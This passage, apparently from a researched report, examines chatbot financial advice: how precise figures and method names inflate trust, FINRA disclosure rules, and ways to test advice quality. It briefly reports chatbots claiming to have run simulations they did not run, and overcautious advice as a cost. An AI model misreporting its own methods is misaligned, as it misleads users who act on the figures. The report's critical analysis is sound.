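| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| Everyone | 200 | +4.7 |

The equation's overall lead of 4.7 points is small compared with how much individual ratings varied (a standard deviation of 21), and there was no sign of it among people with maths, science or technology degrees. Eriksson says the effect was also absent in medicine, but 16 people with medical degrees are too few to tell. People who had read over 100 research reports favoured the equation no less than people who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training can't judge the equation and give it the benefit of the doubt, though the experiment didn't test this.

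This result does not carry over directly to a phrase like "Monte Carlo simulation". Eriksson's equation added no information, so any increase in the rating was an error. The name of a method does add information if the chatbot really used it, so some extra trust may be justified.

Precise numbers can have a similar effect. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a guessing game in which players saw suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from audience members, then chose who would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who gave more precise figures. Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, which covers the same research, explains that people treat precision as a sign of confidence, which isn't the same as expertise.

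Relying more on precise figures is sensible with human speakers, who tend to give exact figures when they know more. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) describe this habit as part of ordinary cooperation in conversation, where listeners expect a speaker to be only as precise as the situation warrants. They also note that the effect disappears when listeners have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. The habit is less reliable with chatbots because a language model can produce extra digits without having more information. By the same reasoning, a user who already distrusts the chatbot may not be swayed by the precision of "$936,464".

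In *When do you trust AI?* (2021), Kim and colleagues report five studies in which precise information from an AI led consumers to rate its recommendations more highly than imprecise information did, apparently because they trusted the precise information more. The size of this effect depended on the accuracy of the AI's information and the quality of the product. The recommendations were for consumer products, where buyers can often tell within days whether the advice was good.

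Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the researchers behind the guessing game, told InvestmentNews that people may become more sceptical of a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong, but that nobody had tested this for investments. That scepticism would be a weak safeguard for a retirement projection anyway, because the user may wait 20 years to find out whether the projection was wrong.

The choice of units can also change how uncertain a figure feels. University of Colorado Boulder's *How numbers can trick your brain* (2026) gives the example of a shop that expects to sell between 30 and 40 twelve-packs of soda a day. In single cans, the same range is 120 wide and can feel much less certain. Similarly, in a retirement projection, "a real return of 3% to 7%" sounds narrow, but for the 45-year-old saver it is a range of $593,000.

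### Forecasts that look more certain than they are

Research on forecasting software suggests that a more elaborate presentation might make a complex future seem knowable. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) covers a study by Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell of two urban planning organisations in the western United States. Both used UrbanSim, an AI-powered simulation that predicts the effects of policy changes 20 years ahead, down to individual plots of land. Leonardi and Leavell call the illusion that such a future is knowable "artificial certainty".

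The planners at Ocean emphasised the detail of the data and showed the public 3D graphics of what would happen. Their audiences came to treat the predictions as reality and saw less need for the planners. At Mountain, planners limited the detail, used plainer charts and presented the software as subordinate to their own judgement, and people there kept the model separate from the real outcome. UrbanSim's design made it difficult to maintain that separation, because it gave speculative scenarios the same visual polish as its more reliable predictions.

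The study drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, but it covered only two organisations, so the different reactions could have had other causes. It was also more about the planners' authority than about whether anybody made a worse decision. Still, the problem with the software is close to the one with chatbots, which can present a guess about stock returns in the same neat table as the user's bank balance.

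None of this work tests whether naming a method changes how people respond to AI financial advice. The closest finance experiment, which rewrote AI advice in an expert's style, used labels that named kinds of adviser, such as a certified planner, rather than methods. Researchers could test the effect directly and fairly easily by showing people the same 72% with no method, with the words "Monte Carlo simulation", and with those words plus the assumed return, and seeing who plans to save less as a result. It is reasonable to guess that borrowed certainty affects many users, but the size of the effect is unknown.

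### What US brokers have to disclose

US securities regulation treats a stated likelihood differently from plain arithmetic. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, generally bans its members from predicting investment performance in their communications. It allows savings calculators because they only work out the result of assumed values. The SEC's *Proposed Rule Change To Amend FINRA Rule 2210* (2026) explains that this exception doesn't cover a calculator that predicts how likely those assumptions or results are. A broker's website could therefore show "$936,464 at a 5% return" as an illustration, but "a 72% chance of reaching $1 million" has to meet the conditions of a separate rule, Rule 2214.

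FINRA's *2214. Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools* applies to interactive tools that use simulations and statistical analysis to present the likelihood of investment outcomes. Many firms use Monte Carlo simulation for this. Along with the results, the firm must clearly and prominently:

- describe how the tool works, what it mainly assumes and where it falls short;
- say that a customer who uses the tool again, or later, may get a different result;
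- where relevant, describe which investments the tool considers, how it selects them, and whether and why it favours some of them;
- display a set warning that the projections are hypothetical and don't guarantee future results.

These duties partly match the four conditions for borrowed certainty.

| Condition | What Rule 2214 provides |
| --- | --- |
| The method actually ran | Firms must give FINRA access to the tool on request |
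| Inputs have a basis | Firms must disclose key assumptions |
| The method suits the question | Firms must describe the method and its limitations |
| The reply includes the possible error | Firms must say that results vary, but needn't give a margin of error |

Under this rule, a broker's tool could still show 72% without showing that the figure would fall to 58% if the assumed return were one point lower. But the customer would at least see the assumed return, and FINRA can require a firm to change a tool or stop offering it until the firm changes it.

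These duties fall on "members", the brokerage firms that belong to FINRA. InvestmentNews' *Follow the rules, ask questions when using gen AI, Finra tells firms* (2024) reports FINRA's reminder that its rules still apply when those firms use generative AI. A broker that built a chatbot to tell customers their chance of reaching a goal would have to comply. A general chatbot from a company that isn't a member falls outside Rule 2214, even if it gives the same person the same 72%. The company doesn't have to make these disclosures, though other laws may apply.

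The rule's exception is for tools that produce simulations and statistical analyses. A broker's chatbot whose output describes a simulation it never ran presumably wouldn't qualify, so its prediction would come under the general ban.

According to Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission has since approved a further FINRA exception, on 15 October 2026, that will let firms give clients projected performance and target returns without an interactive tool. FINRA's *Notices* list 1 February 2027 as the effective date. Firms must have written policies to ensure that a projection is relevant to its intended audience, explain its assumptions and risks, and keep records of its source.

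FINRA's original proposal would also have required firms to have a reasonable basis for their assumptions, since projections could otherwise rest on "guesswork". Mayer Brown's list of the approved conditions doesn't include that requirement, but National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* notes that firms still have to evaluate a projection's source.

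The new exception is mainly for institutions and other sophisticated investors, who have the expertise and resources to understand a projection's limits. Brokers still cannot show such projections to much of the general public, although anyone can get one from a chatbot. In The Daily Upside's *Broker-Dealers Can Finally Show Performance Projections*, the financial adviser Mark Stancato warns that precise-looking numbers make it easier for investors to forget the uncertainty behind them.

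### When the name of a method helps the reader

There is a good case for wanting chatbots to name their methods. "You have a decent chance" gives a reader nothing to dispute. "A Monte Carlo simulation gives you a 72% chance" at least lets them look up what such a simulation needs, and ask for the average return, the volatility and whether the figures allow for inflation. If the reply already includes these, anyone can put them into a spreadsheet. Entering

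`=NORM.S.DIST((20*0.05-LN(2))/(0.12*SQRT(20)),TRUE)`

returns 0.716 for the $500,000 example. Changing the 0.05 to 0.04 shows immediately how much depends on that assumption.

The reader can also work backwards to an assumption that the chatbot left out. Suppose it claims a 95% chance of doubling the money in 20 years, with 12% volatility and no further deposits. Setting *P* to 0.95 in the formula gives a mean log return of 7.9%, or typical growth of about 8.2% a year. A reader who thinks that is too optimistic has a specific reason to reject the 95%, which they could not have found if the chatbot had given the figure without explanation.

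Naming a method also makes a false claim somewhat easier to catch. The results of a real Monte Carlo simulation vary between runs unless the programmer fixes the random numbers in advance. Here, two independent runs of 1,000 trials would agree exactly only about 2% of the time. If a chatbot claims to have run a new simulation in each of three conversations and reports exactly 71.6% every time, it probably hasn't done so. It may have used the formula, which would be fine if it had said so. Identical answers usually suggest that a model repeated a calculation, but here they cast doubt on its claim to have run new simulations. Small differences don't prove that it ran a simulation, though, because a model can vary a guess just as easily.

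The same approach works for the other two methods. A reader who sees "Kelly criterion" can ask where the 55% came from, and one who sees "the 4% rule" can check whether their retirement will last about 30 years. Users who know a method can also name it in the question, much as the structured prompt in the lifetime simulation mentioned lifetime planning.

These benefits go mostly to people who know what to ask. Eriksson's results suggest that readers without technical training may be the most impressed by technical presentation, and they are the least likely to question a volatility figure. A chatbot could help them by stating the most important assumption in the same sentence as the result: "You have a 72% chance if returns average 5% a year, but only 58% if they average 4%."

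## How to measure the quality of financial advice from AI

A chatbot can name its method, state its assumptions and get the arithmetic right, and still give bad advice. Testing the quality of advice is harder than testing arithmetic because researchers first have to decide what good advice is in each case.

### Why there is often no answer key

Opposite financial advice could be right for two people with the same finances. Suppose both have the same salary, a mortgage at 5% and $20,000 to spare. One wants to retire early and can live with losses, so investing the money may suit them. The other lies awake worrying about the mortgage, so paying off part of it may suit them better, and it is certain to save 5% a year in interest on that part.

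The right advice also depends on facts that people leave out. Unpaid rent, a sick spouse or a job that is about to end can reverse an answer, and a grader who reads only the user's message has the same gaps in information as the chatbot.

*FinAutoRubric* (2026), which proposes a way to generate marking criteria automatically, argues that no single set of criteria suits every financial institution, because each has its own professional standard. Correct answers also go out of date. Some benchmarks fix the date of each question, but experts then have to redo the questions one by one to update them to a new date.

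Outcomes are a poor measure of the quality of financial advice because luck affects them. Suppose one chatbot's portfolios earn an average of 1 percentage point a year more than another's, and the gap between their returns varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need (2.8 × 5 / 1)² = 196 years of returns. Adding more clients barely helps, because their returns all depend on the same markets.

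Researchers have tried six main approaches.

| Approach | What it scores | What it misses | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key | Whether a figure or rule matches a known answer | Goals, and questions with several good answers | A $10 slip and a $10,000 mistake can count the same |
| Rubric (a list of weighted criteria) | Whether the reply contains what experts listed | Anything the experts didn't think of | Minor points can make up for a serious omission |
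| Expert grading | An expert's opinion of the reply | What a lay reader does with it | Experts disagree, and good writing may raise the mark |
| Consistency test | Whether advice stays the same when it should | Whether the advice is good | A chatbot that tells everyone the same thing passes |
| Simulated outcomes | How invented people fare with the advice | How real people react | The result depends on how the designers modelled people and markets |
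| Field outcomes | What real people do and how their money fares | Effects that take decades | Luck, or differences between people who ask AI and people who don't |

### Tax returns as an exam with an answer key

Answer keys work better for tax than for any other part of personal finance. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested four Google and Anthropic models on calculating US tax returns for 2024. Its strict score counts a return as correct only if every checked line exactly matches the answer key, while a more lenient score allows each line to be off by up to $5. *TaxCalcBench* treats the strict score as the one that matters because the IRS expects returns to be completely correct.

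DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a newer benchmark from Columbia University, more closely resembles how people ask for help. It contains 55 invented taxpayers, and an accountant reviewed each case and its correct return. The model receives only some of the facts at the start and has to get the rest by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the question asked.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the strictest measure, with no mistakes in the key fields on 64.0% of its returns. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, got the final result right most often, on 81.8% of its returns. Since no model beat 64.0% on the strictest measure, at least 17.8% of Fable 5.1's returns must have reached the right result despite a mistake in a key field, which a taxpayer who checked only the refund would not have noticed.

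On shorter tax questions, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the best score in Vals AI's *TaxEval v2*, at 80.38% on 1 September 2026. Vals AI has now archived that benchmark. Its *Tax Agent Bench* covers US corporate tax, so it is less relevant to households, but the results suggest that models now find it harder to prepare forms and work out which rules and rulings apply than to do calculations. The top score for calculations was 87.97%, while no model scored above 74% on either of the other two tasks.

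A model that gets a tax return right once may not do so every time. micro1, an AI data company, reports that GPT-5.4's high scores on single attempts at tax returns were hard to reproduce because the results depended heavily on early steps. Small risks of error also add up over a long return. If each of ten linked calculations has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 82%.

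Some published scores for repeated attempts may not have been measured directly. *TaxBench*, from Rivet, a company that does tax work with AI, reports that GPT-5.5 scores 73.3% for tax calculations on one attempt and 21.1% for getting all of five attempts right. Raising 73.3% to the fifth power gives 21.2%, and the other eight pairs of scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 fit the same formula to within rounding, so Rivet probably calculated the second figure from the first instead of counting repeated runs. The formula assumes that every question is equally hard. If GPT-5.5 always got the same 73.3% of the questions right, its true score for five out of five would also be 73.3%.

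### Rubrics for questions without one right answer

For other questions, experts can list what a good reply should contain. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, published 600 finance tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria that professionals wrote. A criterion carries a weight from −10 to 10, and negative ones take points away, for example when a reply discusses an irrelevant section of the tax code. The score for a reply is roughly

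score = (total weight of the criteria it meets) / (total of the positive weights)

The benchmark's criteria cover how a reply handles uncertainty and whether a reader can follow and audit its reasoning. Models sometimes reached the right conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning, and grading against an answer key would have counted those replies as correct. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led, with a best score of 0.51 on the full set and 0.39 on the hardest 300 finance tasks. Newer models did better than older ones, so current models would probably score higher. But only 26% of the finance tasks are questions from non-experts, so most of the benchmark doesn't resemble what an ordinary saver asks.

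Language models usually do the grading, because having experts check thousands of criteria for every new model would be too expensive. Akyürek and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's grading with that of experts using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.61 between GPT-4.1 and the experts and 0.59 among the experts themselves, so GPT-4.1 was about as good as a second expert. However, if half the criteria are met, a kappa of 0.59 means that two experts disagree on about one criterion in five.

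Models can also help write the criteria. For the financial reports in ICBCBench, Li and colleagues had experts draft a 100-point rubric, GPT-5.4 refine it, and at least three more experts review it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then marked the reports. If the two models share a blind spot, both could miss the same fault, though the expert review makes this less likely.

### OpenAI's benchmark and expert grading

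OpenAI had more than 50 finance professionals grade ChatGPT's personal finance feature on challenging tasks. The score, out of 100, is a weighted composite of the quality and accuracy of the replies. PPC Land (2026) reported scores for the two models that OpenAI highlighted and three others.

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default for the finance feature | 79.0 |
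| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 59.4 |

GPT-5.5 scored 13.9 points higher in its Thinking version, which reasons before answering, than in its Instant version. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking. These results suggest that using a reasoning model matters more to the user than using the latest model.

The score of 79 is hard to interpret because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the tasks, their number, the marking criteria, how closely the graders agreed, or how a human adviser would score. It also omits the weights used to calculate the score. If quality and accuracy count equally, a model with 90 for quality and 68 for accuracy scores 79, and so does one with 70 for quality and 88 for accuracy. Someone who plans to act on the figures in the advice would much prefer the second model. In early October 2026, after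 GPT-6 Astra came out, the Chinese version of the announcement, *ChatGPT 中的全新个人财务体验* (2026), still gave scores only for the two GPT-5.5 models.

Experts can also be poor judges of some qualities. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, describes a pilot in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote simple definitions of terms such as "annuity". FCA staff gave over 90% of the definitions 4 or 5 out of 5 on every criterion, including freedom from jargon. Automated measures of reading level and of similarity to the original definitions barely correlated with the staff's marks. The similarity measure gave a low score to a definition that improved on the original, and the staff knew too much about finance to judge what would confuse an ordinary reader.

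### The same person, asked twice

A consistency test doesn't require knowing the right answer. If nothing about a person has changed, the advice they get shouldn't change much either. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to advisers' routine question of how much financial risk a client is willing to take.

People don't consistently answer the question of how much financial risk they are willing to take. A US survey asked the same households in 2007 and 2009, with four possible answers from "substantial" risk to none, and 41% changed their answer. Bakshi and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 800 of these households, keeping age, education, income and wealth the same and changing only the answer about risk. In October 2026, they asked seven models what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in shares.

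| Model | Average change in recommended shares (percentage points) | Average change where the answer differed | Change when the same prompt was repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
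| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For someone with $200,000, a different answer would have moved between $48,000 and $70,000 into or out of shares. Only repeating the same prompt would not have revealed this, because the models' answers were then quite stable. The advice changed about twice as much for people under 40 as for those aged 60 and over.

Some movement is right, since a person's attitude to risk can really change, and the 2008 crash fell between the two interviews. To estimate how much was too much, Bakshi and colleagues treated the answer as a noisy measurement of a stable attitude. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, and the other facts in the profile explained 21% of the variation in answers. The fraction of any change in the answer that an adviser should take seriously is then

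*λ* = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

On this basis, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. This depends on several assumptions, including how reliable the answer is. If the correlation were 0.8, higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, six models would still overreact by 30–50%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would react by about the right amount.

The researchers then tried to make the advice more consistent. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the client's new answer was one step from the old one. In one version the client had picked an answer by mistake, and in another the client changed the answer deliberately.

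| How the model gave its advice | Change in shares after a mistaken answer | Response kept when the change was deliberate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 33.5 points | 100% |
| With a note that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| After asking the client about the change | 1.9 points | 112% |

The note made the models give less weight to what every client said, including clients who meant it. In the main sample, it raised the recommended shares from 4% to 22% for clients who wanted no risk. One clarifying question worked far better because it separated the mistakes from the real changes. But this was a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and the client's reply was unambiguous. The test doesn't show whether a chatbot would ask on its own.

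A chatbot could get a perfect score for consistency by recommending 60% in shares to everyone. Bakshi and colleagues guard against this by also dividing the change in the advice a person receives by how much advice varies between people. They don't claim that the models do worse than human advisers, or that any client lost money.

### Using one market history to separate advice from luck

Simulations can control for market luck by testing every adviser in the same market. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the actual returns of about 2,000 Chinese funds from February 2021 to January 2026. It runs each simulated investor through this period once with no adviser and once with each adviser, so differences between the runs can't come from better or worse market conditions.

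The simulated investors are built from language models. One part of each investor focuses on possible losses, another looks for gains, a third copies other investors, and a fourth makes the decision. The investor can consult the adviser but doesn't have to follow the advice. The researchers tuned the investors to match how real users of a Chinese fund platform bought and sold, using 80% of a group of 7,199 people and checking the result on the rest.

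| Adviser | Investor outcomes | Quality of the content | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.09 | 80.98 | 63.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.08 | 76.69 | 62.68 |
| GPT-5 | 64.10 | 68.17 | 61.77 |
| Fixed rules using the investor's profile | 64.85 | 56.28 | 61.09 |
| Neutral information only | 60.99 | 15.37 | 53.96 |
| Fin-R1, a model specialised in finance | 58.66 | 51.04 | 56.39 |

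The fixed rules produced slightly better outcomes for investors than any of the language models. Their 0.75-point lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the models' much better content led to better results. DeepSeek V4 ranked first overall because of how the total score is calculated. The published totals fit weights of 70% for investor outcomes, 10% for content and 20% for "business value", which measures benefits to the platform. Compared with the fixed rules, DeepSeek V4 gained 2.5 points in the total from its content and lost about half a point from its weaker outcomes.

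Even when everyone is tested on the same history, luck can affect the results. Advice to buy a certain kind of fund looks good if that kind happened to do well in those five years. The life cycle simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues avoids this by drawing many possible futures at random and using the same draws for people who follow the chatbot and people who follow the optimal plan. But it assumes that people always do what the chatbot recommends. Gong and colleagues let simulated investors ignore advice, but these investors match real ones only in overall trading patterns and dialogue, and may respond to a persuasive message quite differently from a person.

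### What people do with the advice

In the FCA's other pilot, people had to choose a savings account on a simulated website. One group had a Q&A page, another had a chatbot, and a third had both. People with only the chatbot chose the right account less often than the other two groups. Few people used the chatbot much, but even those who did made worse choices than people with the Q&A page.

People in the chatbot groups were nevertheless more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, so a satisfaction survey would have been misleading. Ahmed and colleagues stress that the chatbot was very limited because people could only choose questions from a set list, so the result is weak evidence about today's ChatGPT. They also cite an earlier FCA trial, published in 2022, in which a simple automated tool improved people's decisions about repaying debt. In 2025 the FCA was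 planning to pilot AI models with the firms it oversees.

None of these studies followed real savings over time. A field trial could give a random half of its participants access to a chatbot and, for some questions, measure the effect within a year by comparing the two groups' card interest, overdraft fees and missed payments. For retirement plans, researchers would have to rely on early signs, such as whether people raised their contributions.

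### Weighting errors by the money lost

All these approaches tend to produce an average, which can hide what matters most to the user. Suppose chatbots A and B each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| Kind of error | Money lost each time | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves out a minor detail | $40 | 16 | 17 |
| Recommends a poor savings account | $500 | 4 | 1 |
| Overlooks a tax charge on a pension | $20,000 | 0 | 2 |
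| Average loss per question | | $26.40 | $411.80 |

Both chatbots score 80%, but B costs its users almost 16 times as much. If a new version of B fixed 15 of the 17 minor omissions, its score would rise to 95%, but its average loss would fall only to $405.80. Rubric weights don't fully solve this, because a weight of 10 makes the worst error count at most ten times as much as the mildest, while the losses here differ by a factor of 500.

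The table assumes that nobody notices the errors. A better formula allows for those that users catch in time:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ *cᵢ* × (1 − *dᵢ*)

where *cᵢ* is the money lost if the user acts on error *i*, *dᵢ* is the chance that the user notices first, and *N* is the number of questions. If 90% of users noticed the missing tax charge, B's average loss would drop from $411.80 to $51.80. Making a ruinous error easy to spot can therefore be worth more than removing many small ones.

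Rare errors make the average loss hard to estimate. Two pension errors in 100 questions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so these errors could cost between $50 and $1,400 per question on average. Testing the topics where errors are expensive separately narrows the range. If pensions make up 5% of real questions, and a separate test of 1,000 pension questions finds 400 such errors, the error rate on that topic is between about 37% and 43%, and the average cost over all questions is between $370 and $430.

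Estimating the cost of an error also involves judgement. A $20,000 loss is a tenth of the savings of someone with $200,000 but all the savings of someone with $20,000, so researchers should report losses as a share of savings as well as in dollars. For investment advice, they should use the average loss across many simulated markets, because the actual loss partly reflects luck. They should also count the cost of overcautious advice.

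### A scoring sheet for a financial answer

A fuller test would score each answer on eight items.

| Item | How to test it | Do existing tests cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct inputs | Compare the values in the calculation with those the user or their bank supplied | For tax returns, by DAPLab |
| Disclosed assumptions | Count how many of the values that nobody supplied appear in the reply | Partly, by Akyürek and colleagues |
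| Reproducible figures | Have another person recalculate each figure from the reply alone | Partly: tax tests check the result, but nobody recalculates from the reply |
| Apt method | Ask experts whether the method fits this person | Partly, through rubrics and tax rules |
| Calibrated confidence | Compare stated confidence with the share of answers that are right | Partly, mostly on other subjects |
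| Clarifying questions asked | Withhold a fact that would change the answer | For tax returns, by DAPLab |
| Cost of error | Estimate the loss if the user acts on the answer | No, though rubric weights are a rough substitute |
| Faults a lay reader could detect | Show faulty replies to ordinary savers and count how many notice | No |

OpenAI's sample reply about saving a little more each month shows how the sheet works. Its inputs come from linked accounts, and a monthly cap on spending is a reasonable method. But it fails on reproducible figures, because its savings estimates don't follow from the spending totals, and a lay reader would probably miss this. If the plan saves $290 a month and the user moves $500 into savings, they fall $210 short every month. The reply also includes no questions, although high-interest card debt would change the advice.

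Adding the eight items into one score would bring back the problem with averages, because a clear list of assumptions could make up for a misread balance. It would be better to report the items separately and fail any answer with an error that could ruin the user. Gong and colleagues similarly give a total score of zero to any adviser that breaks their compliance rules, though all the advisers they tested passed.

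Some of this testing is cheap. Bakshi and colleagues spent about $98 in fees on their audit and all its checks, and $64 on the test of clarifying questions. The two items that existing tests don't cover are more expensive, because someone has to work out what each error would cost, and ordinary savers have to read the replies.
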